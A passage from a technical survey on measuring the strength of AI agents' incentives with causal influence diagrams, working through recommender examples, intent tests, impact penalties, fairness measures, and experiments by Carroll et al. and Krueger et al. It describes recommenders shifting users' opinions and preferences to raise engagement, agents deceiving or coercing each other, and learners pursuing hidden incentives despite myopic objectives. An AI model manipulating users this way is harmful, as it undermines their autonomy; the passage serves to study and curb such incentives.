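The test for intent is whether mild posts would earn at least as much as provocative ones if the user were certain to end up with the opinion that provocative posts produce. Mild posts would then earn $0.6b$. In Case A this is 0.6, more than the 0.4 that provocative posts earn, so the effect on opinion is enough to explain the choice. In Case B mild posts would earn 0.6 against 2.6, and in Case C 0.0006 against 2.0006, so in both cases the recommender would show provocative posts whether or not they influenced opinion.

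In the last row, the designers change the objective and score the recommender as if every user had the opinion that mild posts produce. A strong opinion therefore adds $0.1b$ to the score whichever posts the recommender shows. Carey calls this kind of solution a path-specific objective, because the agent optimises while ignoring the effects of its decision along some paths. The choice now depends only on the sign of $a$, so the recommender switches to mild posts in Case A and makes the same choice as before in the other two cases.

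Cases A and B have the same ICI effect, but removing it changes behaviour in only one of them. Case C's ICI effect is a thousand times smaller than Case B's, but its impact on users is the same. A designer who looked only at the ICI effect would consider Case C almost harmless, although the posts raise the share of users who hold a strong opinion from 10 per cent to 60 per cent.

Another possible measure is how much utility the recommender would give up to keep its influence over opinion. This differs from the ICI effect because the agent can choose new posts after losing the influence, just as it can choose a new policy in the definitions of VoI and VoC. Losing the influence would lower its best utility by 0.3 in Case A (from 0.4 to 0.1) and by 0.5 in Case B (from 2.6 to 2.1). The recommender would therefore give up more in Case B, even though losing the influence would change the posts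 only in Case A.

VoC and the ICI effect can move in opposite directions. If provocative posts in Case B always produced a strong opinion, the ICI effect would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, while VoC would fall from 0.4 to zero. VoC measures the benefit of control that the agent does not yet have, so it shrinks as the agent's control improves.

### Penalising impact instead

A designer can discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty for impact from the objective. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the change in the probability of a strong opinion, it lowers the score of provocative posts by $0.5\lambda$. The recommender switches to mild posts once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6 in Case A, 5 in Case B and about 4 in Case C. The required penalty depends on how much better provocative posts are overall, so it is large in Case C even though influencing opinion is worth almost nothing there.

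Carey points out that such a penalty creates an ICI on the variable it is meant to protect, because the agent gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. He thinks this is sometimes desirable. If political content creators are pushing users towards extremism, the designers may want a recommender that counteracts this. If the worry is only that the system will manipulate people, a path-specific objective is more suitable, since it leaves users free to develop new interests.

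Measuring the distance also requires care, because the same probabilities are compatible with different numbers of changed opinions. Suppose that, of ten equally common kinds of user, six hold a strong opinion after provocative posts and one does after mild posts. The probabilities of a strong opinion are then 0.6 and 0.1. The choice of posts changes the opinion of five kinds if that one kind is among the six, and of seven kinds if it is not.

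Carey's definition compares the same user under two policies, so it gives an impact of 0.5 in the first model and 0.7 in the second. He suggests comparing the two probability distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is about 0.75 in both models. It is also easier to estimate from data, because it doesn't require knowing how the same user would have reacted to different posts.

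### When an effect explains a choice

The intent test comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). When an agent has several reasons to act, it isn't enough to check whether it would have acted differently without its influence on the outcome. Ward et al. give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would be enough to make her donate.

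Both papers therefore let the analyst fix several variables together. An agent intends to influence $X$ if $X$ belongs to a set of variables that meets two conditions. First, fixing the whole set to the values it takes under the chosen policy makes an alternative policy at least as good as the chosen one. Second, fixing only part of the set does not. The second condition excludes side effects, such as the charity newsletter that Alice will now receive.

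Ward and colleagues also ask in which situations an agent intends the outcome. In the version of Case A with ten kinds of user, one kind holds a strong opinion anyway, five do so only after provocative posts, and four never do. The recommender intends to cause the opinion only in the five kinds whose opinion depends on the posts. Guaranteeing the opinion in any three of these five would make mild posts as good as provocative ones, since the gap between the two types of post is 0.3. So 60 per cent of the effect on opinion would be enough to justify the choice.

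Intent depends on which variables the analyst includes in the graph. In the three cases above, the direct benefit of provocative posts is an arrow from $D$ to $U$, and an analyst can fix only variables. Suppose the analyst adds a node $M$ for the immediate attention the posts attract, with $M=D$ and $U=aM+bO$. The probabilities and utilities stay the same. In Case B, fixing $M$ alone gives mild posts a utility of 2.1, fixing $O$ alone gives them 0.6, and fixing both gives them 2.6, which equals the utility of provocative posts. Opinion now belongs to a minimal set, so the recommender intends to influence it.

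The same is true in Case C, where the opinion effect is worth only 0.0005. But if provocative posts cost 0.001 more to produce than mild posts, fixing $M$ alone makes mild posts the better choice in Case C, and opinion drops out of the set. In Case B, the extra cost would have to reach 0.5 to have this effect. The verdict on intent therefore depends on the magnitudes and on whether the analyst represents the direct route by a node.

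Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same sensitivity in a version of the trolley problem where a runaway trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. If one variable represents the collision and another the man's death, someone who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable represents both, the person intends his death. They suggest that the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

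Intent also depends on what the agent believes, so an analyst should compute it in a model of those beliefs. If a recommender wrongly believes it is in Case A, it can intend to strengthen users' opinions even though those opinions do not affect clicks. An ICI concerns the policy that is optimal in the real model, where the effect through opinion would be zero.

Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when something else guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such guarantee and changes its policy only for a strict gain. The behavioural test does not require knowing the agent's utility function.

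### Paths that interact

In the three cases so far, the total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the effect through opinion. In Case B, switching to mild posts loses 2 directly and 0.5 through opinion, for a total of 2.5. The total need not be a simple sum when the value of one effect depends on the other.

Suppose strong opinions produce clicks only if the posts are also provocative, so that

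$$U = -0.2D + D\cdot O$$

Provocative posts earn 0.4 and mild posts earn nothing. Removing the effect on opinion while keeping provocative posts lowers utility by 0.5. Switching to mild posts while keeping the effect on opinion lowers it by 0.4. These losses sum to 0.9, but making both changes together lowers utility by only 0.4. Dividing each loss by this combined loss would give the two paths shares of 125 and 100 per cent.

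In this kind of model it also matters which policy one starts from. Carey distinguishes two forms of intent for this reason. Additive intent is the form already described, in which the analyst gives the alternative policy the same effect on $X$ as the optimal policy has. For subtractive intent, the analyst gives the optimal policy the alternative's effect on $X$ and asks whether it becomes as bad as the alternative:

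$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_{\pi'}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]$$

When effects add together, the two forms of intent agree for a single variable. They disagree in the example just given. Mild posts earn nothing even if the user has a strong opinion, so there is no additive intent. But provocative posts would earn −0.1 if they affected opinion only as much as mild posts do. That is less than mild posts earn, so there is subtractive intent.

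The opposite disagreement is also possible. Suppose a user clicks if the posts are provocative or if the user has a strong opinion, and showing provocative posts reduces the recommender's utility by 0.5. Provocative posts then yield 0.5, while mild posts yield 0.1. If the user were certain to form the opinion that provocative posts produce, even when shown mild posts, mild posts would yield 0.6. This is more than 0.5, so the recommender has additive intent. Yet the ICI effect is zero, because a user who sees provocative posts clicks whatever their opinion is. Under the test, the recommender therefore intends to influence the user's opinion, even though that opinion contributes nothing to its utility.

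Subtractive intent is the more useful test for a designer considering a path-specific objective. With two kinds of post, and mild posts as the baseline, the left side of its inequality is the reward for provocative posts under the new objective, and the right side is the reward for mild posts. The new objective therefore changes the recommender's decision exactly when subtractive intent is present, apart from ties. In the last example, it would not change the decision.

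Overlapping causes can also hide an effect completely. In an 11–0 vote, no single voter could have changed the result, so a measure that changes one vote at a time gives each voter zero. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that avoids this. It equals $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of other votes that would have to change before this voter's vote became decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, and each majority voter's is 1 in a 6–5 vote. These values are not meant to sum to one, and the measure does not depend on utility.

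*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) instead divides the utility function into local contributions, each of which depends on a variable and its direct effects. A variable with no contribution of its own may still matter as a means to something else. Suppose posts affect mood, mood affects opinion, and only opinion directly affects utility. Mood then has no contribution of its own, but the whole ICI effect passes through it. The decomposition shows which outcomes the agent values in themselves, so it complements a measure of incentive strength but cannot replace one.

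### Baselines and ties

The size of an ICI effect depends on which alternative decision it is measured against. Suppose Case B had a third option, extreme posts, which produce a strong opinion with probability 0.9 but directly lose 5 units of utility. Provocative posts would still be optimal. Their effect on opinion would gain 0.5 units of utility compared with mild posts and lose 0.3 compared with extreme posts. An analyst could report the value that is largest in absolute terms, or the value for the agent's second choice. The definition of an ICI favours neither, because it requires only that some alternative make a difference.

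Impact has the same problem. If the baseline is seeing no posts, and 30 per cent of users would hold a strong opinion in that case, provocative posts have an impact of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Mild posts, which had no impact when they were the baseline, have an impact of 0.2 in the other direction.

For intent, changing the baseline can change the answer from no to yes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. Daniel picks the first, which gives him a utility of 8. If he were guaranteed the 5 schools anyway, he would switch to the second programme, which would then give him 9. Guaranteeing the 4 clinics would not make him switch, so by this test he intends to support schools but not clinics. If the only alternative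 is to do nothing, guaranteeing the schools alone would give him 5 and the clinics alone 4. He would do nothing only if both were guaranteed, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer here, and they let the analyst choose which alternatives count.

Experimenters face a similar choice. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that persuade, deceive or coerce one another, compares their success with their success in runs where nobody prompted the agent to exert undue influence. It separately estimates how attempting influence affects success and how deploying an agent with an influence prompt affects it. Suppose a prompt led to an attempt in half of all runs, and each attempt raised the other agent's approval rate by 20 percentage points. Deploying the prompt would then raise the approval rate by 10 points if the prompt had no other effect.

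More than one policy can be optimal, as in a recommender that Ward and colleagues use as an example. Half of the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and users watch anything that matches their preference as well as anything addictive. The system observes each user's preference and receives a reward of 1 if the user watches. Matching every user's preference and showing everyone addictive content are therefore both optimal policies.

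Changing a user's preference always changes the decision under the first policy and never under the second, so the response is 1 or 0 depending on the policy. If matching is the baseline, the impact on exposure to addictive content is 0 under one optimal policy and 1 under the other. The formal definitions require an incentive to be present under every optimal policy, which amounts to reporting the minimum. For safety, the maximum may be more relevant, since training could produce either policy. VoI and VoC avoid the ambiguity because all optimal policies achieve the same utility. The preference has a VoI of zero in this example, but it would be 0.5 without the addictive content.

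A very small change can also break a tie. If addictive content earned 0.001 more, it would be the only optimal choice, and the minimum impact would rise from 0 to 1. Any measure that depends on the optimal policy can change this abruptly.

### Putting incentives on a common scale

Multiplying every utility by a positive constant multiplies VoI, VoC and the ICI effect by the same constant without changing the agent's behaviour, so comparing agents requires some normalisation. Dividing by the best attainable utility does not work, because adding a constant to every utility changes the result but also leaves behaviour unchanged. In Case A, the ICI effect is 125 per cent of the best attainable utility, but this figure falls to less than 5 per cent if the designers award 10 extra points whatever happens.

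Two other denominators are unaffected by both changes.

| ICI effect divided by | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of possible utilities | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00025 |
| Advantage of provocative over mild posts | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.00025 |

The range is simple to use, but it can depend on outcomes that almost never occur. Adding a one-in-a-billion accident with a utility of −1,000 to the model of Case A would reduce the normalised effect from 0.42 to about 0.0005, although the recommender's situation would be practically the same.

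Dividing by the advantage over the alternative comes closer to measuring whether the effect matters to the decision. When effects add up, as they do here, a ratio of at least 1 means that the advantage would disappear without the effect through opinion, which is the condition for intent in the original graph. Statisticians who study indirect effects call this ratio the proportion mediated. The ratio becomes very large when the two options are nearly equal. If $a$ were −0.499 in Case A, provocative posts would be better by only 0.001, and the ratio would be 500. That correctly indicates that the opinion effect decides the choice, but calling the incentive 300 times as strong as before would be misleading.

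Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do propose a graded measure between 0 and 1, but it measures blame for an outcome. Let $\Delta$ be how much more likely action $a$ makes the outcome than an alternative $a'$ would, or zero if $a$ does not make it more likely. Let $c$ be the cost of an action, and let $N$ be a number larger than any of the costs. The degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

$$\Delta\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}$$

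and the overall degree is the largest value over all alternatives. The fraction excuses an agent whose alternative was expensive. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then $\Delta$ is 1, but Bob may deserve little blame. A larger $N$ gives less weight to cost.

In the recommender, $\Delta$ is 0.5 for a strong opinion in all three cases. If the 2 units of direct utility lost by choosing mild posts in Cases B and C count as a cost, and $N$ is 4, blameworthiness is 0.25 in both. In Case A mild posts have the lower cost, so blameworthiness remains 0.5. The calculation does not include $b$, the gain from opinion, so the result is closer to a measure of impact, adjusted for the cost of avoiding it, than to a measure of incentive strength.

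### Larger models

These examples are small enough to solve by hand. For larger ones, Everitt and colleagues point to PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams. VoI, VoC and the ICI effect each require the analyst to solve the model, change it in one respect and recompute an expected utility.

Intent can take much more work to compute, because the analyst may have to search through sets of variables, and 20 variables form more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is harder than NP-complete problems, but they expect that few outcomes will matter to an agent's utility in practice. If there is a fixed limit on how many outcomes an agent could intend together, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of variables and actions.

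When a model has several agents, changing it can also alter how the other agents behave. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a framework for evaluating such changes and for modifying the agents' incentives to meet both qualitative and quantitative specifications. For example, a specification might require that a recommender never respond to a user's race (qualitative) or limit how far its posts can shift the average opinion (quantitative).

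## Estimating the size of an incentive from data

The calculations in the previous section used known functions and probabilities, which nobody has for a real recommender. An analyst has records of past posts and clicks, may be able to run some experiments, and often knows the objective, because the designers chose it. To measure an incentive, the analyst must also know what the system observes, which policy it follows, how its decisions change the variable in question, and how utility depends on that variable when the decision is held fixed. The analyst can learn some of this from data, but several of the measures, including the ICI effect, can't be determined from any amount of data without further assumptions.

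### Observational, experimental and cross-world questions

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Carey uses them to explain which quantities one can measure. The first level is observational, such as how many users who saw provocative posts hold a strong opinion. Past records answer this, but the answer can mislead because the recommender may have picked provocative posts for people who already had strong opinions. The second level is experimental, such as how many users would hold a strong opinion if everyone saw provocative posts. A trial that assigns posts at random answers this. The third level is counterfactual, such as how many of the users who formed a strong opinion after provocative posts would have formed it after mild ones. No trial answers this, because nobody can see only provocative posts and only mild ones over the same period.

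Carey calls the last question cross-world, because it combines the results of contradictory interventions. Some statisticians object that estimating cross-world quantities requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. The definitions of response incentives, ICIs and impact all involve such quantities.

| Measure | What an analyst would have to observe |
|---|---|
| VoI | Utility after randomly assigned decisions, with $X$ recorded beforehand |
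| VoC | Utility after setting both the decision and $X$ |
| Response | The decision in the same case with $X$ at two different values |
| Impact | $X$ for the same user under two policies |
| ICI effect | Utility under one decision, with $X$ at the value it would have had under another |

When the agent is software, an analyst can sometimes observe both the actual and the counterfactual outcome. The analyst can run a grade predictor twice on the same application, changing one input and holding the random numbers fixed, to measure exactly how the predictor responds to that input. This does not work for race, because race is not an input. The analyst would need to know which school the same student would have attended if they had been of another race.

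Experiments can at least narrow the range of a cross-world quantity. In the earlier recommender example, a trial would find strong opinions in 60 per cent of users after provocative posts and 10 per cent after mild ones. The share of users whose opinion depends on the posts must then lie between 50 and 70 per cent, the values in that example's two models.

### When data determine the ICI effect

To compute an ICI effect, an analyst needs the expected number of clicks when users see posts $d^*$ but hold the opinions that posts $d$ would have produced. No real user is in this position. In a graph where posts affect clicks only directly and through opinion, the SCIM's assumption of independent noise terms solves the problem:

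$$\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[U_{X_d}] = \sum_x P(x \mid do(d))\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(d^*),\, x]$$

One noise term determines which opinion a user would form after posts $d$, and another determines whether the user clicks, given the posts and the opinion. Because the two are independent, the analyst can average over them separately. With a single randomised trial, the analyst can estimate the distribution of opinions from the users who see $d$ and the click rate at each opinion from the users who see $d^*$.

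Randomising the posts does not make the noise terms independent, however. Suppose half of all users are enthusiasts, who click with probability 0.8 whatever their opinion, while the rest click with probability 0.2. Provocative posts give a strong opinion to 80 per cent of enthusiasts and 40 per cent of other users, and mild posts give one to 10 per cent of each group. Opinion has no effect on clicks, so the true ICI effect is zero. But among users who saw provocative posts, those with a strong opinion click with probability 0.6 and those without one click with probability 0.35, because enthusiasts are more likely to have strong opinions. The formula therefore gives an effect of

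$$(0.6 - 0.1)\times(0.6 - 0.35) = 0.125$$

clicks per user. If the analyst can tell who the enthusiasts are, applying the formula within each group gives the correct answer of zero.

Measuring more variables does not always help. Suppose posts affect a user's mood, and mood affects clicks both directly and through opinion. Whichever posts users see, half end up in a good mood and half in a bad one. Opinion copies mood, and a user clicks if opinion and mood match. Provocative posts also earn a direct bonus of 0.1, so they are optimal.

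Two models fit this description. In one, a user's mood is the same whichever posts they see. In the other, provocative and mild posts always put a user in opposite moods. Any experiment on posts, mood and opinion gives the same results in both models. To find the ICI effect, we keep the provocative posts and the mood they produce, but give the user the opinion that mild posts would have produced. If mood does not depend on the posts, this changes nothing and the effect is 0. If the moods are always opposite, the user's opinion and mood no longer match, so the user does not click and the effect is 1.

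Pearl gave conditions for identifying indirect effects in 2001. With Chen Avin and Ilya Shpitser, he extended them in 2005 to effects along any chosen set of paths. When noise terms are independent, the obstacle to identifying such an effect is always a variable like mood, which the decision affects and which influences utility both along the chosen paths and by another route. They called this variable a recanting witness because it would have to take one value on one route and a different value on the other.

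Carey concludes that measuring the strength of incentives from realistic data will require either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test. He also considers whether designers could extract the agent's own causal knowledge and use it to calculate incentives. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent which achieves its goals under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned the causal structure of its environment. But real systems do not cope with every possible change to their environment, and what they have learned may be spread over millions of weights, which would make it hard to extract. The theorem also covers only experimental questions, so it gives no reason to expect that an agent could answer cross-world ones.

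### Measuring impact by experiment

For impact, a more testable definition is already at hand in the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Carey suggests:

$$\sum_x P^{\pi^*}(x)\,\ln\frac{P^{\pi^*}(x)}{P^{\pi'}(x)}$$

An experimenter can estimate this by assigning users at random to one policy or the other and recording their opinions. The result depends on which policy counts as the baseline. In the recommender example, swapping the two policies changes the result from 0.75 to 0.55.

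This definition can miss changes that cancel out across users. If half of all users hold a strong opinion under each policy, the divergence is zero, even if every user would hold the opposite opinion under the other policy. Carey's original measure would then be 1, its highest possible value.

Audits of deployed recommenders make a similar comparison. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with those in a chronological feed, and finds that the algorithm amplified divisive content.

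Such data measure impact against a baseline, but they do not show how much of the impact serves the objective. An audit would give identical results for Cases B and C in the previous section, because the recommender shows the same posts and shifts opinion by the same amount in both, even though the shift is worth a thousand times more to it in Case B. An algorithm might select divisive posts because users click on them immediately, or because reading them makes users more likely to click on other things later. To separate these effects, an auditor would need to know how engagement depends on users' states of mind when the posts stay the same. That requires the assumptions behind the ICI formula and a measurement of what users think or feel.

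The posts in a feed are the algorithm's decision, while any change in users' opinions is downstream of that decision and may take much longer to appear. A chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's influence if earlier recommendations affected which accounts people follow.

### Estimating shifts in users' preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict, before deploying a recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and the item the user chooses as a vector $x_t$. The user's engagement is the product $x_t^{\top}u_t$, which is larger when the item suits the user better.

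Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a known choice model. In this model, users pick an item from a list, and the probability of picking an item rises exponentially with the engagement it would give them. A neural network predicts a user's next preferences from their past lists and choices, so the method does not have to assume a rule for how preferences change. During training, the network learns to predict preferences that would explain, through the choice model, what users chose next.

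To evaluate a new recommender, the analyst simulates users one step at a time. At each step, the network predicts a user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list, the choice model picks an item, and the analyst adds that choice to the user's history.

Carroll and colleagues then need a baseline for judging the predicted shifts. One candidate is the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" preferences that the user would develop with a recommender that offers items at random, which approximates having no recommender at all. They measure the distance from either baseline as

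$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

where $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ stands for the baseline preferences. The items are those the user chooses under the recommender being tested.

This distance is close to an ICI effect. It measures the engagement that would be lost if the chosen items stayed the same but the user had the preferences another policy would have produced. The ICI definition instead fixes only the lists and lets the user choose from them again. The distance also averages over the baseline preferences separately from the chosen items, which in effect makes an independence assumption of the kind Carey describes.

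Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because real users' preferences are not available for checking the estimates. The simulated users all start with similar preferences and gradually adopt ones they expect to be easier to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic model. In two regions of the preference space, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their preferences into those regions. The dataset contained 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each.

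The experiments compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with a long-term one trained by reinforcement learning. Penalised versions of both were also rewarded for engagement as scored by the initial and natural preferences. The table gives total engagement per user when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The last column, the distance from natural preferences, is the difference between the other two.

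| Recommender | Engagement | Same items scored by natural preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender earned the most engagement, but only because it had changed what users wanted. If users had kept their natural preferences, the same items would have had negative value for them. The penalty lowered the recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent and the distance by more than 90 per cent.

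Outside a simulation, an analyst would have only the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues evaluated the same two long-term recommenders with that model, the estimated distance was 3.53 instead of 8.58 without the penalty, and 1.54 instead of 0.71 with it. The estimates rank the two correctly, but they make the distance without the penalty about twice the distance with it, when it is really twelve times as large. Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the penalised recommender still ranks above the unpenalised one on the sum of the three engagement scores. This also holds when both train entirely on the learned model. A designer choosing between two recommenders may need only the ranking, but these estimates would be a poor guide to the size of the incentive.

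The method also depends on the choice model being roughly right. In the simulation, a somewhat incorrect choice model made the predictions only slightly worse. Better choice models predicted users' choices more accurately, so an analyst with real data could use prediction errors to improve the model. But Carroll and colleagues chose the environment so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they warn that not all real settings will be like this. They also expect real users' preferences to change in more complex ways. The results are therefore a test of the method and provide little evidence about the size of the incentive on any actual platform.

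### Fairness

Fairness researchers have a theorem about incentives that gives a yes or a no, and some measures that give a number. In symbols, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$ if

$$P(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, a) = P(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every pair of values $a$ and $a'$, and every set of observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that can occur together with $a$. The left side is the probability that a person with attribute $a$ would have received decision $d$ if the attribute had been $a'$ instead.

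By the theorem of Everitt and colleagues from the previous section, all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when $A$ has a response incentive. In the grade predictor, both race and gender have paths to the prediction, so a badly chosen policy could be unfair with respect to either. But the graph admits a response incentive only on race, so there is always an optimal policy that is fair with respect to gender.

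The theorem does not measure how unfair the optimal policies are, and data may not be enough to determine how many people the unfairness affects. Suppose 60 per cent of students of one race and 40 per cent of students of another attend a good school, and the predictor gives a high grade to exactly those who do. Race has no causes in the graph, so its average effect on the probability of a high predicted grade can be calculated from the data as the difference between the two percentages, which is 0.2. But the same data are consistent with anything from 20 to 100 per cent of students getting a different prediction if their race had been different.

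Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, use a measure that ordinary records can supply. They ask whether a predictor $\hat Y$ makes the gap between two groups larger than it is in the outcomes $Y$ that the predictor learns from. The gap in a variable is the difference between its averages in the two groups, and *introduced total variation* (ITV) is the gap in the predictions minus the gap in the outcomes, ignoring signs:

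$$\text{ITV} = \big|\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid a_1] - \mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid a_0]\big| - \big|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_0]\big|$$

In the paper's main example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test from whether they studied mathematics or statistics. Eighty per cent of the men studied mathematics, and 80 per cent of the women studied statistics. Mathematicians pass with probability 0.51 and statisticians with probability 0.49, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. If the model minimises squared error, it predicts these probabilities, and ITV is zero. If it must predict pass or fail and minimises the number of mistakes, it predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap between its predictions for men and women is then 0.6, so ITV is 0.6 − 0.012 = 0.588.

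The two versions have the same graph and differ only in the loss function. The information that produces the larger gap is worth very little. With equal numbers of men and women, a model is right 51 per cent of the time with the degree as an input and 50 per cent without it, so the VoI of the degree is 0.01.

Ashurst and colleagues also show that a graph allows a model in which every optimal predictor has positive ITV if and only if the sensitive attribute is d-connected to at least one requisite input. If the best prediction is always the expected outcome, as with squared error, the attribute must also not be an input, and the graph must admit VoI for it. In that case, giving the predictor access to the attribute removes the incentive.

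They illustrate this with a music course whose entrance test wrongly fails 10 per cent of talented women and no talented men, although men and women do equally well in the final exam. A model that predicts the exam result from the entrance test alone, using squared error, has an ITV of 0.04. Adding gender as an input reduces ITV to zero. The prediction for women who failed the entrance test then rises from 0.10 to 0.14, but the prediction for women who passed drops slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, and a talented woman who passed might reasonably object to that.

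Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables, 1,000 for each of the two conditions, to see how often a permitted incentive is present. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20 per cent of the models that met the general condition and minimised mistakes, and in 16 per cent of those that met the stricter condition and used a loss like squared error. These figures show how often the incentive exceeds a given size in these models, which the argument from Meek's theorem cannot establish. But they depend on how the models were drawn, and real hiring or admissions data might give very different figures.

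ITV is fairly easy to measure in a deployed system, because it requires only the average prediction and average outcome in each group. But a positive value does not prove that the system had an incentive to widen the gap, because the theorems concern optimal predictors and a trained model may be far from optimal.

A negative ITV can also hide an effect along a particular path. Suppose human reviewers give both degrees a score of 5 but unfairly add one point for men and subtract one for women. A model that sees only the degree and again minimises squared error learns to score mathematics at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so ITV is −1.28. The degree didn't affect the reviewers' scores, but the model penalises statisticians because most of them are women. Ashurst and colleagues define a path-specific version of their measure, which is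 0.72 for the path through the degree. This version is harder to estimate than ITV because it typically requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact functions.

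## Experiments with trained agents in simulated environments

In a simulation, researchers write the environment's functions and probabilities themselves. They can train one agent where the graph admits an unwanted incentive, change the objective to remove a path from the graph, train another agent, and compare the two. Carey works through formal examples but runs no experiments on AI systems. The theorems concern optimal policies, which training may not find.

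*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses three terms that help to describe the results. An incentive is *present* to the extent that some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would show the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner does show it. The extent to which an incentive is present depends only on the environment and the objective. Whether it is revealed or pursued also depends on how the system learns.

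### The same payoffs under different training algorithms

Krueger and his co-authors studied systems whose outputs change their own future inputs. A recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by making its audience easier to predict. Designers might hope to avoid the second by training the system only on immediate accuracy.

To test this, they built environments simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current action $a_t$ and its previous one:

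$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac12, \qquad \beta = -\tfrac12$$

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. In the graph, an arrow runs from the action to the current reward, and a path runs from the action through the next state to the next reward. The graph admits an ICI on the next state if utility includes the next reward, but not if utility is the current reward alone. The researchers trained agents on the current reward alone, so an agent that mostly cooperated failed the test.

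Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every few steps, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but many of these populations cooperated. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and with more frequent copying.

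One reason is that selection over several steps favours learners that have benefited from their own earlier cooperation. But the effect also appeared when selection happened at every step and used only the latest reward. A learner that has been cooperating for a while has just earned 0, and one that has been defecting has just earned −0.5, so even this procedure tends to copy cooperators. The diagram of a single learner's objective was correct but left out the selection process, so the conclusion drawn from it did not apply to the whole system.

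A learner can fail the test even without a selection process. Krueger et al. tried a Q-learner that estimates the immediate reward of each action, usually takes the one with the higher estimate, and acts at random one time in ten. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Because such an agent usually repeats its last action, most of its experience comes from the two cells of the table where its current and previous actions match, and cooperation looks better in those cells. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, whereas in the others they settled at about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. The failures required a particular starting point, including an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

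The payoffs were the same in all these runs, but the agents' behaviour ranged from constant defection to frequent cooperation. How often an agent cooperates is therefore a poor measure of how much cooperation is worth.

The researchers could restore the intended behaviour by moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, a method they call context swapping. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next instead of itself. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some small populations where learners were copied very often.

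### A simulated audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender picks an article type to show one user. The user becomes more interested in that type of article, and if users of their type like what they are shown, they become more likely to return. In the diagram, paths run from each recommendation to later accuracy through users' interests and through the mix of users. The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict the current click. The researchers compared 20 such learners with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

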